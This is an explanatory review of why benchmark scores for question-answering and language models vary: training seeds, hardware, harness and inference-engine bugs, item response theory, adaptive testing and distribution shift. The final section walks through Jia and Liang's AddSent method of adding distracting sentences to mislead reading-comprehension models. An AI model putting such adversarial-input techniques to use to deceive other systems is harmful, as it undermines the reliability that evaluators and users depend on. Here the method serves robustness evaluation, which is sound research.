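### How often published scores come back

Published scores in language research are often hard to reproduce exactly. Belz and colleagues collected 549 attempts to reproduce a published score under conditions as close as possible to the original. Of these, 36 produced no score, for example because the code didn't run. Of the other 513 scores, 77 (15%) were identical to the original. (The review gives 14%, which is 77 out of all 549 attempts.) About three-fifths of the remaining scores differed from the original by more than 1%, and about a quarter by more than 5%.

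When the score changed, it was worse in 258 cases and better in 178. If random variation in training were the only cause, the split should be more even, although many of these scores come from the same few papers and aren't independent. Belz and colleagues find the imbalance hard to explain when the conditions are meant to be the same. One likely cause is the winner's curse. Developers who train a system several times tend to publish the best run, and someone who repeats the work gets an ordinary one.

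Scores can change without changing the ranking. The review describes how Rodrigues and colleagues recreated six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. Only one score matched the original, and the others differed by up to 3.6 points, but the six systems finished in the same order.

### One network, trained again and again

In *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, Crane (2018) trained the same small neural network repeatedly, changing one condition outside the network at a time. The network does *answer selection*, which means it ranks a list of sentences by how likely they are to contain the answer to a question, rather than picking a span as the SQuAD systems do.

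Crane's main measure is *average precision*. For each correct sentence, it takes the share of correct sentences among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. If the correct sentences are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The system's score is the mean over all questions.

Crane used two datasets, TrecQA (100 test questions) and WikiQA (243). The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each experiment. For comparison, the last row gives the median difference in score between a newly published system and the previous best, calculated from Crane's lists of earlier results.

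| What Crane varied | TrecQA | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the network's own code (9 versions) | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Version of PyTorch, the software library (5 versions) | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Maths library and make of processor | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Number of processor threads (1 to 6) | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary processor or graphics processor (GPU) | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Random seed (200 seeds) | 0.039 | 0.071 |
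| *Median published gain* | *0.008* | *0.008* |

The number of threads (parts of the calculation that run at the same time) can affect the result because computers round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A different number of threads, maths library or GPU can change the order. Each training step builds on the previous one, so a tiny rounding difference can grow until the network ends up with quite different parameters.

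The random seed has a more direct effect, because it determines the network's starting parameters and which parts of the network the program switches off at each training step. Crane calls it by far the largest source of variation. The range of scores across code versions is larger, but the evidence for it is weak. Five of the nine versions gave identical scores, and the whole range comes from the other four. Crane had to run those four outside his controlled software environment, and their results changed every time he ran them.

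Among the remaining comparisons of libraries, processors and thread counts, only the newest PyTorch version on TrecQA gave a statistically significant difference. But with 100 test questions, a significance test would miss many real differences.

The range over 200 seeds exaggerates how much scores typically vary between runs, because the gap between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 200 runs span about 5.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation would then be about 0.007 on TrecQA and 0.013 on WikiQA, and two single runs would typically differ by 0.010 and 0.018 respectively. A gain of 0.008 is still smaller than either difference. By the earlier power formula, detecting it reliably would take about 12 training runs of each system on TrecQA and 40 on WikiQA.

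These numbers shouldn't be applied to SQuAD, which has about a hundred times as many development questions as TrecQA has test questions, so the random effects of a training run have more chance to cancel out. But the three sets of SQuAD scores differ enough to suggest that these effects don't cancel completely.

Even a method without any training can give different scores. Crane tested a simple formula that adds up the words a question and a sentence have in common, giving rare words more weight. It scored 0.701 on TrecQA, higher than the eight oldest published systems in his list. Yih and colleagues had earlier reported 0.653 for the same baseline. A developer who compared a new system with the lower figure could report a gain 0.048 larger without improving the system.

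### What fixing the seed achieves

Reusing a recorded seed usually makes a run repeatable on the same machine, but it doesn't make the run typical. Crane trained the network with the same 200 seeds on a CPU and on a GPU. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.29 between the two sets of scores on TrecQA and 0.32 on WikiQA. A seed that gave a middling score on one machine could give one of the best or worst on the other.

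The two kinds of hardware gave practically the same average result over all 200 seeds. This is the best argument for Crane's main remedy, which is to report the distribution of scores over many seeds instead of a single score. Readers can then compare two systems across many runs, so the comparison doesn't depend on a lucky seed. The obvious objection is that this takes too much computation, since Crane could do 200 runs only because his network is small and trains quickly.

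He also recommends publishing the complete software environment or, failing that, the trained model. His stored models gave consistent results even under settings that would have changed the outcome of training. This supports Stanford's practice of keeping the trained systems, at least for networks of that period.

### A reading test that marked good models down

Evaluators rarely retrain the language models they test, so everyone testing a given model uses the same parameters. The software around the model has become more important. This software, called an *evaluation harness*, prompts the model, extracts its answers and marks them, and each of these steps can change the score.

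In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, added the reading test DROP to its public leaderboard. DROP's questions require a reader to find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. The company's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* (2023) traces the low scores to two faults.

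One problem was in how the scoring program cleaned up text. The program converts numbers to a standard form, so the reference answer "10" becomes "10.0". Models often wrote "10", two line breaks, then "Passage:" and the start of an invented passage, because the examples in their prompt had that layout. The program split text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage:" as a single piece, which wasn't a number. It therefore left the "10" unchanged, and "10" didn't match "10.0".

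The other fault was that the harness cut off each answer at the first full stop. A model that began to write "12.25" was left with "12", so no model got any decimal answer right. When a model answered and then continued into its invented passage, the harness kept everything up to the first full stop, and the extra words lowered the model's F1. Models that copied the prompt's format most faithfully lost the most, and these tended to be the better ones.

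Hugging Face had saved the models' outputs, so it could cut each one at the first line break and rescore it. The new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other tests, but they were approximate because the saved outputs were missing the ends of decimal numbers. A proper correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the leaderboard's latest full update had taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP instead.

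The harness had followed DROP's official scoring code very closely, and every model went through the same program. Identical code is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if it suits some models' output better than others'. The problem recurred with GSM8K, the leaderboard's test of school mathematics. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the test stopped answers at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard after testing more than 11,000 models, as its *OpenEvals* page notes.

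### One test, three programs

Another discrepancy on the same leaderboard concerned MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. It has no passages, but it shows the effect of the harness clearly because the right answer is always one of four letters. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far below the figures in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) compares three programs for running the test:

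- The original program, from the test's developers, looks at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- Stanford's HELM takes the model's most probable output and requires it to be the correct letter.
- The harness of the non-profit group EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

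If a model's most probable next word is "Zygote" but it prefers the correct letter to the other three, it gets a mark from the original program and none from HELM. Six of the eight models in the comparison scored as follows:

| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
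| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B is third of these six with two of the programs and first with the other. The bottom of the table changes too. Falcon 7B seems hardly better than guessing, which would score 25%, by the original method, but it passes LLaMA 7B when the program compares complete answers. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original, and Hugging Face had to rerun all its models.

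Even when they run the same program, developers can choose a prompt that suits their model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes companies for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts. In response, Stanford gave every model the same simple prompts and published all the prompts and predictions.

### Prompts, limits and extraction

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured several of these choices separately. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B answered 1,319 GSM8K problems once, and three programs extracted the final answers from the same saved text. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

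The limit on response length, counted in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), matters just as much. With a limit of 256 tokens, the same model scored 51.6%, and the harness cut off 59% of its responses. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.2%, and raising the limit to 4,096 barely changed the score. A limit that was more than enough for SQuAD's short spans could easily cut off a model that reasons before it answers. When Verma switched on Qwen's reasoning mode with a limit of 256, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

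The prompt usually includes a few solved examples. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3 8B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. He tested only one model and five orders, and he doesn't identify the cause. A range that wide may well reflect whether the scoring program could read the model's answers, as well as whether the answers were right.

In one experiment, Qwen3 14B scored between 75% and 77% on MMLU with three reasonable set-ups. With a fourth, it scored 21%, which is worse than guessing, because the evaluation program looked for the answer letter in a position where the model's prompt format didn't put it. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. An evaluation program that works for one family of models can therefore give wrong scores for another without any visible error. Because the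 gap differs between models, adding a fixed number of points afterwards can't correct the scores.

### The same model in different software

The harness relies on an *inference engine*, the software that loads a model and computes its output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on four tests with five popular engines and a reference program. They kept the models' parameters, the prompts and the hardware the same. They also always selected the most probable token, which should remove all randomness.

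The largest gap was for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, on GSM8K. It scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Most of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalized repeated words, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. None of the four tests involves reading a passage. Such a penalty could do particular harm in reading comprehension if the engine also counts the words in the prompt, because a good answer often repeats words from the passage.

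These are extreme cases. For the three Qwen3 models, the engines' GSM8K scores were within 0.4 points of each other. In 19 of 20 comparisons, each covering one engine and one test, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference program. In the exception, two models swapped places on a test with 198 questions. One led by five questions with the reference program and the other by one question with the engine LMDeploy, so chance could explain both leads.

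Running a model with different code can change its answers more than its score, just as two different systems can have similar scores but different answers. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the GSM8K problems, although its score fell by only 17 points. A list of the questions that a model gets wrong, like the error profiles of BiDAF and DrQA, therefore depends partly on the engine used to run the model.

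### Rounding, batches and hardware

After Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, small differences remained, and these come from rounding. In Crane's experiments, rounding changed the trained parameters. Here the parameters are fixed, but rounding can change which token is most probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the most probable next word was "know", at 49.75%, ahead of "have", at 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the response can differ too.

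The size of the effect depends on how precisely the computer stores its numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. Yuan and colleagues ran each model in 12 set-ups, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three *batch sizes*, meaning the number of prompts that the computer processes together. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 set-ups, in points:

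| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the deviation is about one point, still enough to reverse a close ranking. DeepSeek's model varies more on AIME because it writes very long chains of reasoning, which give a small difference more opportunities to grow. Scores on a reading test with answers of a few words should therefore vary less, unless the model reasons at length first.

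Batch size matters because the computer adds numbers in a different order when it processes several prompts together, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A model's answer can then depend on which other questions share its batch. In the forum thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user of Hugging Face's leaderboard reported that a model's F1 on DROP fell from 0.206 to 0.146 when the batch size went from 2 to 8. Hugging Face confirmed that batch size affects tests with written answers and said that it always used a batch size of one. A six-point drop is more than rounding would normally cause, and the user also saw blank answers, so something else may have gone wrong.

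More precise arithmetic helps, but is slower and takes more memory. A less demanding option is to recalculate only the last step in FP32, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that this increased the share of identical outputs between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. With batches of eight or more, the benefit disappeared.

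For models that work as agents, the harness also supplies the tools, controls what the model sees and handles failed attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. The better harness may have made the model more useful, so the difference isn't an error in the way the DROP scores were, but each score measures the model and harness together.

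### What evaluators should publish

In 2018, Crane thought one sentence was enough to give the PyTorch version, processor, number of threads and maths library used in training. Conferences have since introduced longer checklists. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, adopted one in 2019, and two others followed by 2021, according to Belz and colleagues.

Many papers don't identify the software they used. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 whose authors had run language models themselves. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers that offered no code named the inference engine. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories they could identify, 63% listed the software the code needs.

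There is no single agreed standard for language models, but the recommendations of Verma, Yuan and colleagues, and Pape and colleagues fit together well. An evaluator who runs a model should publish:

- the exact version of the model, its number format, the inference engine and its settings, and the hardware
- the full prompt, including any examples in their order
- the limit on response length, the share of responses that reached it and the rules for stopping
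- the program that extracts and marks the answers, preferably after checking it against a sample marked by hand
- the result on every question, so that others can make paired comparisons

Yuan and colleagues add that evaluators should either average several runs with some randomness and report error bars, or use FP32 if they can do only one run. An unlucky set-up can still distort a ranking when the evaluator describes it fully, so Pape and colleagues also advise leaderboards to test models with two engines where possible and report the difference. Verma recommends using separate practice questions to choose the length limit, raising it until almost no responses are cut off and the score stops improving.

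An evaluator can't see the engine, hardware or batch used for a model that runs only on a company's servers. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the model's exact name, the date and all the settings, repeating important tests, and treating the results as valid for that date. Once the company withdraws the model, nobody can rerun it. But if the evaluator has published the model's answers, others can still score them again, as Hugging Face did when it discovered the faults in DROP.

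## Which test questions separate strong systems from weak ones

A leaderboard's average gives every question the same weight, but questions that nearly every system gets right, or that none does, hardly affect the ranking. The ranking depends mostly on the remaining questions, some of which have wrong reference answers.

*Item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied it to SQuAD 2.0 in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021).

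### Ability, difficulty and two kinds of flaw

Their formula gives the probability that a system answers a question correctly:

probability = λ ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

- θ is the system's ability.
- β is the question's difficulty.
- γ is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates systems above its difficulty from systems below it.
- λ is a cap between 0 and 1. If a question is so flawed that even excellent systems rarely match the reference answer, λ is low.

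Take a strong system with an ability of 2, a weak one with an ability of 0, and a hard question with a difficulty of 1. With γ and λ both at 1, the strong system's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and the weak system's is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1), or 27%. Changing one value at a time gives the other rows:

| Question | β | γ | λ | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
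| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Hard, with high discrimination | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Flawed, with a low cap | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 22% | 8% |
| Flawed, with negative discrimination | 1 | −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

On the last question the weak system does better, which should make anyone suspicious of the reference answer.

Software estimates these values from a grid that records which system got which question right, by searching for the abilities and question values that best fit the grid. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same number to every θ and every β doesn't change how well they fit.

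In the simplest version, γ and λ are 1 for every question, so two systems that answer the same questions and get the same number right receive the same ability, no matter which ones they got right. Ranking by ability can therefore differ from ranking by accuracy only because the fuller versions give more weight to questions with high discrimination.

### What the SQuAD submissions showed

Rodriguez and colleagues had about 1.9 million answers to the 11,873 development questions, from 161 submissions. They also had test-set answers from 115 of those submissions. They first checked the formula by hiding 10% of the answers and predicting them. Every version of IRT predicted them better than a logistic regression that could use features such as the words in the question.

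They then drew two separate samples of development questions, ranked the systems on each, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy at every sample size, and the advantage was largest for small samples.

IRT's advantage over exact match disappears when all the questions are used. The rank correlation between the development set and the test set was 0.953 for exact match and 0.950 for ability. Among 115 systems, about 154 of the 6,555 pairs change order between the two sets when ranked by exact match, and about 164 do when ranked by ability. This comparison leaves out λ because the full formula overfitted the data. IRT is therefore more useful to someone who can use only a few hundred questions than to a leaderboard with the full set, like Stanford's.

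Rodriguez and colleagues also sorted the development questions by difficulty, after removing those with negative discrimination. Five of the systems scored as follows, in percent:

| System | Test set | Hardest quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Net on Albert | 91 | 79 | 97 |
| RoBERTa | 87 | 63 | 95 |
| BERT + Synthetic Self-Training | 83 | 42 | 94 |
| ARSG-BERT | 75 | 85 | 98 |
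| Tree-LSTM + BiDAF + ELMo | 58 | 19 | 70 |

About four-fifths of SA-Net's lead over BERT + Synthetic Self-Training comes from the hardest quarter of the questions. This is partly true by definition, because a question counts as hard when most systems miss it, which leaves little room for improvement on the rest.

ARSG-BERT did better than SA-Net on the development questions but 16 points worse on the hidden test. It also scored 89% on the quarter of questions with the lowest discrimination, where SA-Net scored 78%. Many of those questions have faulty reference answers, so a system that matches those answers has probably learned the development set's mistakes. ARSG-BERT's fall from about 95% to 75% on the hidden test suggests the same problem without any IRT, but low-discrimination questions could help detect it in a dataset that has no hidden test.

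### Finding wrong reference answers

The fitted values for four questions show what IRT can detect:

| Question | γ | β | λ | Systems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the Normans team up with in Anatolia? | 8.01 | −1.41 | 0.94 | 64% |
| What reform was attempted following the Nice Treaty? | 2.10 | 2.38 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| What are two examples of types of Turing machines? | 3.24 | 3.86 | 0 | 0% |
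| Why did the demand for rentals decrease? | −9.63 | −0.48 | 0.61 | 47% |

The first question is a good test. The Normans joined Turkish forces, but the passage also mentions an Armenian state, which misleads weaker systems. By the formula, the probability of a correct answer rises from about 1% at an ability of −2 to 90% at −1.

Exact-match scoring makes the second question look very hard. Its reference answer is 16 words long, and only one system matched it exactly, although the average F1 was 0.55. IRT takes the marks as given, so when exact match rejects reasonable answers, the question's estimated difficulty goes up.

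In the Turing machine question, the passage lists six types, but the reference accepts only one pair. No system matched it, and the cap fell to 0. The rentals question wrongly presumes that demand for good rental units fell, when the passage says that the number of units did. The formula gives a system with an ability of −1 a 61% chance of matching the reference, and one with an ability of 0 less than 1%. Stronger systems may have abstained, which SQuAD 2.0 allows.

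Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups, to see whether negative discrimination reliably indicates mistakes. Questions with negative discrimination, and questions where IRT had predicted the systems' answers badly, were flawed or wrong much more often than the rest. However, agreement among the three people who labelled the questions was only 0.344, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published comparison uses one person's labels. With ten questions per group, the results justify using negative discrimination to decide which questions a person should check first, but not to delete questions automatically.

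*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven multiple-choice tests. For each question, it compared whether the models' answers were better explained by the chance of choosing the reference answer rising or falling with a model's ability. Of the 200 questions where the evidence most favoured a falling chance, 95% had a wrong reference answer.

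That figure calls for some caution, because GPT-5.4 labeled references as wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, a correct reference can be both flagged and confirmed as wrong. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the reference, reached 91.5%.

Land and Bikel also found a modern counterpart to ARSG-BERT in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a *reward model*, which scores other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong references, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests, but the answers alone don't show which.

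### What a single ability leaves out

Item response theory requires every system's result on each question, and only Stanford has those results for SQuAD's hidden test set. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish per-question results as standard practice.

A more basic limit is the use of a single ability value for each system. DrQA correctly answered 1,033 questions that BiDAF missed, although BiDAF had the higher score. If BiDAF's ability value is also higher, the formula gives BiDAF a better chance than DrQA on every question with positive discrimination. Under the formula, DrQA's wins on those questions can then only be luck, even if DrQA is better at some kind of question.

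A multidimensional version gives each system several abilities. Rodriguez and colleagues fitted a version with ten abilities, which predicted the hidden answers well, but they had little success working out what the abilities were. The clearest patterns they found concerned how many systems got a question right and whether the passage contained an answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) also tried several abilities and got worse results than with one ability per test.

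### Datasets that still separated strong models in 2021

IRT can compare whole datasets as well as questions. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) trained 18 language models on 29 datasets and saved each model at five stages of training, which gave them 90 sets of answers from models of widely varying ability. Their formula adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, but has no maximum to account for flawed questions.

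"Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory" measured how steeply the probability of answering each question correctly rises with a model's ability, at the level of the best model, ALBERT-XXL-v2. A steep rise means that a slightly better model would do noticeably better on that question. Quoref, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MC-TACO (common sense about time) had the most such questions. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank, which test whether one sentence follows from another, had few.

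SQuAD 2.0 was among the datasets with the hardest questions but not among the three best at separating strong models. A hard question can't separate models if they all miss it. For about 16% of the NewsQA questions, for example, all 90 sets of answers were wrong.

Datasets where the model selects a span of text from the passage had the highest discrimination. Vania and colleagues point out that this may only be because a passage contains so many possible spans that a weak model can't guess the right one. High discrimination doesn't make span selection the best test of understanding.

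These results apply to the models of 2021. By 2025, HellaSwag was too easy for tracking the training of even a fairly small model, OLMo2-7B. Hofmann and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on HellaSwag hardly changed over the last 30% of training, although its estimated ability kept rising.

### Asking fewer questions

If some questions are much more informative than others, an evaluator can ask only those. With λ at 1, the information that a question provides about a system is:

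information = γ² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the system's probability of answering correctly, and a question provides the most information when p is one half. For the strong system in the first table, the hard question provides 0.197 and the easy one 0.0066, about one-thirtieth as much. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). Reducing it to 0.3 would take 57 questions like the hard one, or about 1,670 like the easy one.

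The simplest approach is to choose a fixed subset. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 questions, less than 1% of MMLU, and estimated models' full scores with an average error below 2%. An *adaptive test* instead chooses each question according to the answers so far, as some computer-based exams do for people. Hofmann and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the published answers of 102 earlier models.
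2. Ask the new model a question and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Find the unused question with the most information at that ability, ask it and update the estimate.
4. Stop after a set number of questions, or when the standard error is small enough.

This method was tested on six models at many points during training and compared with choosing questions at random. *Rank distance* is the gap between a model's rank on one test and its rank on another test of the same skill. *Fluctuation* is how much a model's score jumps between successive points in training, relative to the overall change. Lower values are better for both measures.

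| Measure and number of questions | Random, accuracy | Random, ability | Adaptive, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance, 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance, 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance, 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation, 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from measuring ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from choosing questions adaptively. Results on the fixed *tinyBenchmarks* subsets fluctuated more than results on random subsets of the same size (30.5 versus 19.8). Questions with wrong reference answers tend to have low discrimination, so the adaptive test rarely included them. On MMLU, a 100-question adaptive test contained 0.01 such questions on average, compared with 0.75 for a random test.

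*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports needing up to 90% fewer questions by using question values from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, 41 of 5,600 questions estimated a model's accuracy with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random questions. On WinoGrande, another test of common sense, the error was 4.8 points with 70 questions and 4.9 with 100 random ones. The method mainly reduces the number of questions needed, and errors of two to five points are too large for ranking close competitors.

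In one example from Li and colleagues, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on harder questions with higher discrimination. To check that such differences aren't noise, they split each test at random and ranked the models on both halves. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 by accuracy and 0.981 by ability. On HellaSwag, it was already 0.994 by accuracy and rose only to 0.996 by ability.

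### Where shortened tests fail

Shortened tests are least reliable for new models that are better than all earlier ones. Questions that no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues note, so the test can't rank them by difficulty. Li and colleagues estimated question values from models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. The average error in estimated ability on ARC, a science test, was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

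*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of predicting a model's full score on a test from its results on some of the questions, using 19 tests. For models stronger than those used to fit the methods, few methods did better than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. Even for models of similar strength, a random sample combined with a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods.

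Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose questions that predict the total score without duplicating one another. Given results from at least 30 earlier models, their subsets did better than the IRT-based ones on tests marked right or wrong. They too advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models might pass or fail every question. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that a well-chosen random subset works best when results from only a few earlier models are available, and remains competitive when there are results from thousands.

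Item response theory needs many varied test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large tests can give unreliable model rankings and estimates of question properties when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. A long list of models may also be less varied than it seems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and those came from 50 combinations of model family and size.

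Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and concluded that no proportion of questions is safe to remove from every test. Separating two nearly equal models may take almost the full test. Adaptive tests make this harder because they give different models different questions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the tests overlapped by only 11% to 23%, which left few shared questions for a paired comparison.

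## Whether the ranking holds on other texts

Every SQuAD passage comes from Wikipedia, but most people who need a reading-comprehension system want to use it on other text, such as contracts, emails or news reports. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the text a system was trained or tested on and the text it is later used on. Scores usually fall after such a shift. The ranking would stay the same if every system's score fell by the same amount, so the average fall matters less here than how much the fall varies between systems.

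### One distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. The added sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the correct answer stays the same. In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF models answered correctly. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

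Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list. Here it picks "Central Park".
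3. About 50 grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the system and keeps the one that makes it answer worst. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random, so every system gets the same sentence.

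Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 development questions. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent. Seven of the systems scored as follows:

| System | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
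| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

On the original passages, the BiDAF ensemble led the Mnemonic Reader ensemble by 0.9 points, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. With AddSent, it trailed by 12 points, which is too large to be chance. Combining several BiDAF models added 4.5 points on the original passages but nothing with AddSent. Among all 16 systems, 40 of the 120 pairs changed order with AddSent.

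The added sentences rarely fooled people. The majority answer of three crowdworkers had an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages and 89.2 with AddOneSent. It fell to 79.5 with AddSent, but AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions, and people make occasional mistakes on any of them. For the four systems studied most closely, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

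The likely reason is that these systems looked for words shared with the question. The BiDAF ensemble more often answered correctly despite the added sentence when the question and the original passage had a four-word phrase in common. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) reports a similar pattern in BERT. When a question shared more words with the passage, BERT models were more likely to answer it correctly, but also more likely to give an answer when the question had none. Shuffling the order of the sentences in SQuAD passages lowered BERT's F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5.

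Why Mnemonic Reader did better than the others is less clear. Jia and Liang suggest that it benefits from comparing the passage with itself. But DocQA does this too, and it scored 36.4 when Miller and colleagues later ran AddSent on 93 SQuAD submissions, barely above a copy of BiDAF at 35.8.

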